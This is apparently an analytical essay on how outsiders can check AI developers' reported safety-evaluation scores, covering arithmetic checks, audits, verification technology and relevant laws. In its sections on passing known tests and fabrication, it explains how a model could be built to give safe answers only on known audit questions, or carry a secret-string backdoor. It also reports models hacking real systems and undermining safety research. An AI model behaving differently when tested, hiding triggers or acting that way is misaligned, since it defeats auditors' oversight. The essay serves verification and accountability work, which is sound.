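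The abstract doesn't give the number of safety claims, but GRIM's arithmetic implies at least 57, the smallest number that can produce both safety percentages. The difference between safety claims and the rest would be barely significant, at about the 5% level, with 57 safety claims, but clear with 114, the next multiple. The reported confidence interval for the overall figure, 33.5% to 42.8%, is about what 412 independent claims would give. Claims from the same document are probably similar in how well they are supported, so the real uncertainty is likely larger.

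A reporting standard makes it easier to grade reports consistently. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts. A report must give the number of items, the number of runs, the uncertainty, the grader and the model version. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent organisation that vouches for it. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a bad test can meet every criterion if the developer describes it fully.

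*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the criteria to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports date from spring 2025 and were among the most detailed of their time. Usually two of the three researchers, who had also helped write the standard, graded each test separately. All three researchers then discussed the grades and sent them to the companies for comment. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight were fully met by at least one. No report gave an example question, fully described how the testers tried to get the best performance from the model, or specified what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

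Each company left out things that another had included. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and gave no human scores, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three, although one comparison was unequal because the experts had taken a harder version of a virology test. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes an even less detailed report, in which a developer mentioned expert tests of weapons risks but gave no quantitative results.

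Some of this secrecy is reasonable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* recommends publishing the main findings of biological safety tests, sharing detailed methods only within trusted networks, and keeping private datasets and specific vulnerabilities confidential. But knowing how many questions a test has would hardly help an attacker. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada asks evaluators to document their metrics, datasets and procedures.

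Readers can also miss bad results that a developer does publish. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to the analysis, the card had a reassuring headline and gave worse safety results less prominence. In one test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research. Readers need the underlying rates to interpret this ratio, which could describe a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%.

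Simula found similar problems in OpenAI's documentation and concluded that Anthropic disclosed more about contamination than its competitors did, although Anthropic had stopped giving some details. Anthropic had also added a safeguard that lowered the model's performance on certain advanced tasks without notice to the user. An outsider who reran a test of those tasks could get a lower score than Anthropic did and wrongly suspect inflation.

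### What each check needs

The table lists what an outsider must know to use each check. "Helps" means that the check works without the information but may mislead.

| Check | Item count | Number of runs | Rounding | Spread | Grader and scoring rule | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIM | Needed | Needed | Needed | – | Needed | Needed |
| GRIMMER and SPRITE | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
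| Classifier scores | Needed, for each class | Needed | Needed | – | Helps | Needed |
| Limit after zero failures | Needed | Needed | Needed | – | Helps | Helps |
| Variation between runs | Needed | Needed | Helps | Needed | Helps | Helps |
| Answer-key ceiling | Helps | – | – | – | Needed | Helps |
| Bounds for omitted tasks | Needed | – | Helps | – | – | Needed |
| Comparison with a rerun | Needed | Needed | Helps | Helps | Needed | Needed |

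Three examples show how much of this developers provide: the opening table of harmful-request scores in Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1, the three prompt-injection scores in the text of OpenAI's Astra card from the same month, and the safety results in Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a predecessor of Gemini 4. These are prominent results from three large developers but not a random sample.

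Anthropic's table has nine percentages, five for models without added instructions and four for the same models on claude.ai, except Mythos 5, which isn't available there. The table doesn't give the number of prompts, so GRIM can't check any of them. Knowing the number of prompts would help with only one percentage, because the others probably come from more than 10,000 answers each, enough to make every two-decimal percentage possible.

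All nine percentages have a margin of error, however, so an outsider can again work back to the number of independent answers and test whether the margins agree with one another. For a score p with an ordinary 95% margin m, that number is

n = p(1 − p) × (1.96 / m)²

| Model | Answers implied, API | Answers implied, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 3,600 | 28,000 |
| Opus 5 | 53,000 | 28,000 |
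| Sonnet 5 | 55,000 | 62,000 |
| Fable 5 | 26,000 | 36,000 |
| Mythos 5 | 27,000 | – |

Most of these answer counts make sense. Anthropic combines answers with and without extended reasoning when a model offers both, which could explain why Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 have about twice as many API answers as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5.1's 3,600 is the exception. In the card's separate tables for child safety and self-harm, Fable 5.1 scored 99.90% ± 0.15% on harmful child-safety requests on the API, which implies about 1,700 answers, and 99.30% ± 0.34% on risky self-harm requests, which implies about 2,300. These are probably two of the 16 policy areas in the overall score, yet together they imply about 4,000 answers, more than the whole test. That makes a smaller test an unlikely explanation for the 3,600, and rounding can't account for the difference.

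So the margins are probably not all ordinary 95% intervals. Clustered failures could explain the wide overall margin, or one of the margins may be wrong. Knowing the number of prompts in each area would help readers tell which explanation is right.

OpenAI reports that Astra's robustness to instructions hidden in outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, and that the model scored 99.99% when users tried to override higher-priority instructions. The card gives these three figures without item counts or margins of error, so readers can't check them with GRIM. If every attempt counted equally, the 99.99% must come from at least 6,667 attempts, because a single failure in fewer would give 99.98% or less. The card's jailbreak table does include 95% confidence intervals, so readers can estimate the number of answers there, as they can for Anthropic's scores.

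Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* discloses even less, giving its internal safety results only as percentage changes from an earlier model. An improvement of one point could be a rise from 60% to 61%, which hardly matters, or from 98% to 99%, which halves the failures. Outsiders can't test any of these results with checks that need the score itself.

### Two models with the same refusal rate

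Suppose a developer tests two models on 400 harmful requests, 50 in each of eight categories. Each model refuses 380 of them, so both score 95.0%.

| Category | Failures, first model | Failures, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 4 | 20 |
| Chemical weapons | 1 | 0 |
| Cyberattacks | 3 | 0 |
| Fraud | 2 | 0 |
| Self-harm | 2 | 0 |
| Violent extremism | 4 | 0 |
| Illegal drugs | 1 | 0 |
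| Stalking | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 20 |

The first model fails on a small share of prompts in every category. The second helps with 40% of requests about biological weapons, and these account for all 20 of its failures. Anyone who saw the individual results would notice this pattern immediately. If failures fell on prompts at random, the chance that all 20 would land in one category would be less than one in 10^17.

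A reader who saw only the overall score could not tell the models apart. Both scores pass GRIM, and the usual formula gives both a standard error of 1.1 points. An analyst who treated the eight categories as a sample of possible hazards would get a standard error of about 0.8 points for the first model and 5 points for the second. A surprisingly wide margin of error can therefore be a sign that failures are concentrated in certain categories. This may be true of Fable 5.1, whose extra failures were mostly about illegal substances.

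The developer could expose the difference by publishing eight numbers instead of one, though categories that are too broad can still hide failures. Anthropic's harmful-request test covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, or 112 combinations. If each combination had the same number of requests, a model could fail every request in one of them, such as weapons requests in Hindi, and still score 99.1% overall. Under the same assumption, Fable 5.1's score of 99.53% on claude.ai could hide a failure rate of up to 53% in one combination. There is no evidence of such a gap, but the overall score can't rule it out.

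### Invented results that pass every check

A developer who fabricates results by starting from whole counts can pass GRIM and the other arithmetic checks. To report a 95% refusal rate without running the test, it could invent 380 refusals out of 400, split them across categories, and calculate the margin of error at 95% confidence, which is 2.1 points. If it also invented 368 refusals for the previous model, that model would score 92.0%, and the new one would be 3.0 points better with 37.5% fewer failures. Recalculating these figures would never reveal a conflict, because they all follow from the same invented counts.

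Statistical checks catch some people who invent numbers by hand, because their numbers tend to be too regular. Someone could avoid this with a short program that simulates 400 answers, each with a 95% chance of refusal. The simulated results would have the same distribution as honest results from a model that really refused 95% of the time. A check that uses only the reported numbers would therefore flag invented and honest reports at the same rate, so a check that wrongly flags 1% of honest reports would catch only 1% of invented ones.

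To do better, an outsider needs information that the fabricator doesn't control, such as results from a rerun. Suppose the real refusal rate is 80%. An auditor who reran a random 40 of the 400 prompts would expect eight failures. If the rate were 95%, eight or more failures would occur only about 0.07% of the time, so the auditor wouldn't have to repeat the whole test to detect a large lie.

Item-level results also make fabrication harder, since the developer would have to invent 400 believable answers. Carlisle found much more false data when he had each patient's measurements, but many of the people he caught had copied parts of a spreadsheet. An AI developer could produce convincing records more easily by instructing the model to refuse anything suspicious, running the test, and handing over the model's real answers without mentioning the instruction. The file would show no sign of fabrication,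 and only a rerun or a record of the test setup would expose the problem.

### Omissions that leave no trace

A developer can give a misleading summary using only accurate numbers. Suppose it compares a new model with the old one on 20 safety tests, the two are equally safe, and luck decides each comparison. The new model will do better on about ten tests, and if the developer publishes only those, the model will seem to have improved at everything. When a developer discloses how many tasks it dropped from a test, readers can calculate the best and worst possible scores, as they could for GPT-5's 23 missing coding tasks, but they can't do this for whole tests they don't know about.

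To expose dropped tests, a developer would have to list every evaluation it ran, preferably in a plan it published before seeing the results. Developers rarely do this. Reuel and colleagues' database had a field for a link to such a plan, and it was empty for every benchmark.

Developers announce some changes to their tests. OpenAI's Astra card notes that the company retired two older prompt-injection tests because recent models had become too good at them. Anthropic revised its test of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards by removing two tasks that no longer worked, adding seven, and switching to a newer model for detecting cheating. It reran the revised test on three older models, so the comparison within the card is fair, but readers can't compare the results with those in earlier cards. Publishing one model's scores on both the old and new versions would show how much of a change in scores came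 from the test itself.

The choice of prompts can be just as hard to see. Reed and colleagues describe a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons in Anthropic's Claude 4 card. A reader knows the denominator and can apply GRIM, but can't tell whether the questions ask for simple facts or a detailed plan. An example question with the dangerous details removed would help, as would a description of how the developer chose the items and how many it rejected. OpenAI disclosed that half of the prompts in its jailbreak tests came from an attacking model it hadn't used to generate training data. Separate scores for the two halves would show whether the model had learned to resist new attacks or mainly those resembling its training.

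Even the answer format can hide an increase in a dangerous ability. OpenAI's card for o3 included a virology test in which the model chose one correct answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. The test's creators later recommended a harder format, in which the model must find all the correct answers. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had named the format it used and published its card before the recommendation came out, so this isn't evidence of deception. But a reader who saw two scores of 59% would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology.

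A dangerous ability can also go unnoticed if testers don't try hard enough to bring it out. This effort, called elicitation, includes writing better prompts, supplying tools, allowing more attempts, and undoing the training that makes a model refuse. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, a developer that allows only one attempt could truthfully report a 30% success rate, even though the model would succeed at least once in ten attempts 97% of the time.

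A developer could expose weak elicitation by reporting the number of attempts, the tools, the amount of computing power and the number of refusals. It could also plot the score against the amount of effort. If the score was still rising at the highest level of effort tested, the model could probably do better. McCaslin and colleagues warn that some reports give results only for models with their safeguards in place, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

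Lenient graders also produce scores that are correct but misleading. Suppose a grader approves 95% of a model's answers, and experts who read a random sample of the approved answers find that 5% are harmful. The model's failure rate is then about 9.75% (the 5% the grader rejected plus 5% of the 95% it approved), nearly twice the reported rate. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that a language model can recognize answers from its own model family and grade them more favorably.

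The rate of agreement between the grader and human experts isn't enough to rule this out. If only 5% of answers are harmful, a grader that approves everything will agree with the experts 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa, one of the measures that McCaslin and colleagues recommend, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If 95% of answers are labelled harmless, a grader that approves everything has an observed agreement of 95%. Its expected agreement by chance is also 95%, so κ is zero. A developer could make the problem clearer by reporting how many harmful answers the grader missed and how many harmless ones it flagged.

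A score can be calculated correctly and still be inflated by contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. Suppose 40 of 400 questions were in the training data, and the model gets all of those right and 70% of the others. Its score is 292/400, or 73%, so contamination has added three points. The developer could reveal this by searching the training data for test questions and reporting scores with and without the ones it found. The search would miss paraphrases and discussions of the answers, so scores on newly written questions would still be useful.

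### Passing a known test

McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which deliberately manipulated emissions tests by giving its diesel cars software that recognised laboratory tests and reduced emissions only then. A developer that knows an auditor's questions could do the same with an AI model.

The reason this works is easy to prove. Let K be the set of questions that the developer knows the auditor will ask. Take any unsafe model and build a second one around it as follows:

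- If a question is in K, return a safe answer prepared in advance.
- Otherwise, return the unsafe model's answer.

The second model passes every test that uses only questions from K, and it is exactly as unsafe as the first on everything else. Adding questions the developer also knows doesn't help, and neither does better statistical analysis, because the auditor still has no data on the model's other behaviour. A developer could produce such a model without designing it that way, by repeatedly training a large model on the audit questions. The model might memorise safe answers without becoming much safer elsewhere.

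The auditor can do much better with secret questions. If the auditor draws them at random from the kinds of requests the model will face, after the developer has fixed the model, the rule of three applies whatever the developer did beforehand, so 300 passes without a failure limit the failure rate to about 1%. This requires that the model can't tell the auditor's questions from ordinary requests, and that the developer doesn't change it after the audit. (Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that customers get the same model that the auditor tested.)

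An auditor can also use secret questions to test whether a developer prepared for the ones it was shown. The auditor writes 500 questions, shares 400 chosen at random with the developer, and keeps the other 100 secret. If the model later fails five of the secret questions and none of the shared ones, the developer probably prepared for the shared ones. If it hadn't used them in any way, the chance that all five failures would be among the secret questions is about 0.03%. The selection has to be random because otherwise the model might have failed the secret questions only because they were harder.

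Testing a model on random questions puts an upper bound on how often it fails on ordinary requests, but provides almost no evidence about failures that depend on a secret phrase. Suppose someone trained a model to help with any crime if the request contained a particular random string of eight characters, each from a set of 32 symbols. An auditor who tried a million of the 32^8, or about 1.1 trillion, possible strings would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, while anyone who knew the string could use it every time. The auditor would probably need access to the training data, the code or the people involved to discover it.

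Auditors also have trouble keeping their test questions secret from the developer. If an auditor reaches the model through the developer's interface, every question passes through the developer's servers, where the company can save it. A careful auditor would therefore write new questions for the next audit, or run the model on computers the developer can't monitor.

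## Audits and legal powers to see withheld records

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models posed little risk of catastrophe. Anthropic gave a fuller internal version to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed whether the models might cause a disaster by pursuing goals that Anthropic didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call this risk low as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

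The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public version would have had too favorable an impression of the monitoring and no way to notice. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

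The reviewers worked only from the internal report, so they couldn't compare its examples with the monitoring logs or check whether Anthropic had picked typical ones. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

### What private records have exposed

METR had already found a wrong count in an earlier risk report. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The model had reached the top of most relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey asking 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none thought the model met this threshold.

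The system card disclosed that five of the respondents had at first given a less reassuring answer, and that Anthropic had then contacted them to clarify. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports, based on private correspondence, that one of the five never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

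The questionnaire, which METR also saw, had bigger problems than the miscount. The most reassuring answer was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the chance was 45% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so anyone who gave a lower-risk answer because they had misread the question kept that answer. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of those conversations. METR (2026) originally rated the miscount a significant issue, then dropped the point from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the report.

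Sometimes a developer finds an error just by preparing records for an outsider. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests, which it had found by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling files for METR discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Similarly, a request for patient data at the journal *Anaesthesia* led six research teams to report errors in their own papers.

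METR had much more access for its next assessment, published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public report had said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

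The public sentence was literally correct, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The arithmetic checks could not have caught this, because the public report gave no figure to check.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to reveal that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have read that evidence differently, but the public can't yet check METR's interpretation.

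### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level includes all the access from the levels below.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What an auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through the API, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
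| 2. Moderate | Months | Some access to the model's internals; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use and decisions; interviews across the company | Sophisticated fraud; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Years | All models, training data and detailed logs; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
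| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The step from level 1 to level 2 is the important one for checking a reported score. A level 1 auditor runs its own tests and largely trusts the company's account of its internal ones. A level 2 auditor reruns a sample of the company's internal evaluations to verify that they were done as described, looks for cherry-picked results, and confirms that the audited model is the one customers get. If a level 2 auditor had rerun Anthropic's cheating test on Claude Opus 4 before release, it would probably have found that the rate with the instruction was closer to 19% than the published 5%.

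By this standard, the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues doesn't reach level 1, because they didn't test a model for it. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Writing in January 2026, they expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only with heavy investment. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that audit AI companies or campaign for audits, including METR, so they have some interest in concluding that more auditing is needed.

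### Whom the evaluators depend on

Auditors in most industries are paid by the companies they audit, which gives them a reason to be lenient. According to METR (2026), its agreement to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1 before release was unpaid, which avoided this problem. But METR depended on Anthropic for most of its evidence. The company supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire, made an employee available for an interview and gave METR ten business days of access to the model. METR drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR approved the final text.

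*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time. The objection about authority seems the most serious. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic several times despite the social ties, but it can't compel Anthropic to show it a record the company wants to withhold.

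Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports wider doubts about the field's independence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also want standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. For audits at levels 3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

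Even an independent evaluator achieves little if the company ignores its findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examines 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. Of the findings in these reports, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of these (86.0%), the researchers found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of 211 adverse findings, and only one of those 40 cases involved binding action.

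The 86% probably overstates how often companies do nothing, because a company counted as having acted only if it announced a particular fix and credited the finding that prompted it. Companies may also fix problems without saying so, but outsiders can't check those fixes, so the effect for them is much the same.

### Reasons for withholding results

Developers have four main reasons for keeping item-level results private, and each has some merit. The table lists what each reason covers and what a developer could still release.

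| Reason | What it justifies withholding | What the developer could still release |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous content | Dangerous questions and answers | The grade for each item; full text to vetted experts |
| Contamination | Items it plans to use again | Retired items; a small sample that it then replaces |
| Privacy | Conversations with real users | Grades; rewritten prompts |
| Trade secrets | Training methods and internal tools | Grades, item counts and the rules for scoring |

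None of the four reasons justifies hiding the number of items, and a bare list of passes and failures rarely reveals much. The main exception is a breakdown by hazard. If a developer published that its model helped with 40% of requests about biological weapons, attackers would know where to concentrate their efforts. The developer could give that breakdown to a regulator immediately and publish it after fixing the problem.

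An auditor can learn much more from a random sample of full results than from a score, while seeing only a few of the test items. Suppose a test has 400 items and the grader marked 10% of them incorrectly. An auditor who reads 40 random transcripts has about a 99% chance of seeing at least one incorrect grade. The auditor has to choose the sample, and the developer has to commit to a final version of the complete file beforehand. Otherwise, the developer could alter the chosen transcripts before handing them over.

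The developer can lock in the file's contents without showing them to anyone by publishing the file's *hash*, a short fingerprint that a standard formula calculates from the contents. Changing a single grade would change the hash. A developer could submit a hash to a regulator before every release, at almost no cost and with no risk of exposing secrets. When OpenAI's published hallucination rate for Astra went from 4.2% to 2% and back, submitted results would have let an investigator check which figure was on file at launch. But a developer could still run a test ten times and submit only the best run. To prevent that, it would have to submit its testing plan before the first run and keep a record of every run.

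A secure reading room suits material too sensitive to copy. The auditor reads the transcripts on the company's premises, under a confidentiality agreement, and leaves with only notes the company has cleared. This works for all four reasons for withholding records, including trade secrets. But everyone else still has to trust the auditor, as METR's redacted assessment illustrates. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a plausible commercial reason and arguably a safety reason too, but the public can't judge whether each redaction was necessary.

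### Proving a score without showing the data

Two technologies could in principle let a developer prove that a score is correct while keeping the model and the questions secret. The first is trusted hardware, meaning a chip that can run a program in a sealed area of memory and vouch for the result. Brundage and colleagues include it at level 4. An evaluation would work like this:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that puts the questions to the model, grades the answers and calculates the score.
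2. The chip loads the program into sealed memory, which the computer's owner can't read or change.
3. The developer supplies the model and the auditor supplies encrypted questions, which the program decrypts only inside the sealed area.
4. The chip calculates hashes of the program, the model and the questions, and the program runs the test.
5. The chip signs the score and the hashes with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. This signed statement is called an *attestation*.
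6. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key, and compare the hashes with the expected ones.

The attestation proves that a genuine chip ran the agreed program on those files and got that score. The developer also never sees the questions, as it could if auditors tested through its own servers. However, the proof depends on the chip being secure, and the developer may own the chip. In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to widely used chips extracted signing keys using less than $1,000 of equipment, and someone with a stolen key could sign any score.

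The second technology, the *zero-knowledge proof*, relies on mathematics instead of a sealed chip. In one common design:

1. The developer publishes a *commitment* to the model and the questions, similar to a hash, which fixes them without revealing them.
2. Both sides agree on the calculation, and software translates it into a very long list of equations.
3. The developer runs the test and records every intermediate value. If it followed the agreed calculation, these values satisfy all the equations.
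4. The developer encodes the values in two polynomials that are identical if every equation holds and different if even one fails. It commits to them too.
5. The verifier picks a random point, and the developer reveals the value of each polynomial there, with random masking so that the values disclose nothing else.
6. If the two values match, the verifier accepts the score.

Two different polynomials of degree d can have the same value at no more than d points. If the verifier chooses from p possible points, a false score therefore gets through with a probability of at most

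d / p

With a degree of one billion and 2^128 possible points, that is less than one in 10^29. But the proofs are slow to produce. zkLLM, a system published by Sun, Li and Zhang in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving 400 short answers would take about 100 hours, and leading models are much larger.

Neither method proves that the test was fair. A developer could still produce a valid proof of an inflated score by training its model on the test questions, adding a hidden instruction to refuse anything suspicious, using a lenient grader, or proving only the best of ten runs.

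An auditor can close some of these gaps by choosing the questions after the developer has committed to the model, and by inspecting the instructions and the grader. The developer would also have to prove that customers get the model it committed to. People would still have to judge whether the questions measure anything important, because no proof can establish that.

### Which laws reach a false score

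California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify that evidence. Large developers must publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose any involvement of outside evaluators, which they can do in a system card (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*).

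The same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, notes an exemption for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a risk is catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The ban would probably cover a falsified score on a biological weapons test, but it wouldn't cover an inflated coding score. An honest mistake like the one in Opus 4's cheating rate would probably be exempt. The final law sets the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. Lawmakers had cut it from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

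SB 53 requires summaries, not item-level results. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator with a subpoena could still get it. California's attorney general has subpoena power under older laws. The attorney general's office announced in September that the state had used this power on OpenAI in an investigation into incidents involving the company's models (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). SB 53 itself didn't cover OpenAI's hacking incident, according to Pho (2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

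In November, California sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's Office alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The central allegation is about how OpenAI ran its tests, not about a wrong score, but the case could bring internal testing records into court.

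AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois as the other states with frontier AI laws. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have made large developers keep enough detail about their tests for others to repeat them. The governor and legislators later agreed to replace most of the text with terms close to California's. The revised act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, lets the state's attorney general sue over false statements and missing reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

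The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator the most direct access. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, including evaluation results, and to test the models itself or through appointed experts. It can fine a developer, including for incorrect or misleading answers to such a demand, up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover false statements to the Commission more clearly than false statements to the public.

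A voluntary code of practice supplements the act. Most leading Western developers have signed at least its safety chapter, though Meta refused. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office reports on models that pose systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a grader got 10% of the items wrong, five samples would have a 41% chance of including at least one of its mistakes. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and 50 would raise the chance above 99%.

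Older consumer-protection laws cover misleading claims about almost any product, and regulators can usually demand the evidence behind a claim. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission alleged that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text. Workado settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable evidence.

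| Law | False statements it covers | Records it can compel | Known use over an AI test figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Material ones about catastrophic risk | Published results and regular summaries | None |
| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act | Mainly those made to the Commission | Documents, results and access to the model | None |
| Consumer protection | Misleading claims about products | Evidence for the claim | Workado, Pieces Technologies |

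### The Pieces settlement

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarised patients' records for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with the company under the state's consumer-protection law. The attorney general alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and may have deceived hospitals.

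Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had represented its hallucination rate accurately. It also said the attorney general's announcement misrepresented the settlement, which contained no finding that its products were unsafe. Pieces paid no fine. No court ruled on the figures, and the settlement didn't include a corrected rate, so we still don't know whether the advertised one was wrong. For five years, Pieces must either define any such metric in its marketing and explain the calculation, or hire an independent auditor to substantiate the metric.

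To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 outputs contain a severe hallucination, a company would have to grade about 300,000 outputs and find none (by the rule of three, 3 / 0.00001). If it found one, it would need to grade about 474,000. If a clinician took five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, 300,000 summaries would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person.

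Even a product whose true error rate was as low as claimed might fail this test. If the true rate were 1 in 200,000, the chance of finding no severe hallucinations in 300,000 outputs would be only about 22%. A company could use an AI grader to save time, but if the grader missed half of the severe hallucinations, the company would need 600,000 outputs with none flagged.

The meaning of the rate also depends on whether the company counted hallucinations per sentence or per summary. If a typical summary had 20 sentences, a rate of 1 in 100,000 sentences would mean a severe hallucination in about one summary in 5,000. A hospital that produced 500 summaries a day would then see one about every ten days, compared with one every 200 days if the company had counted per summary.
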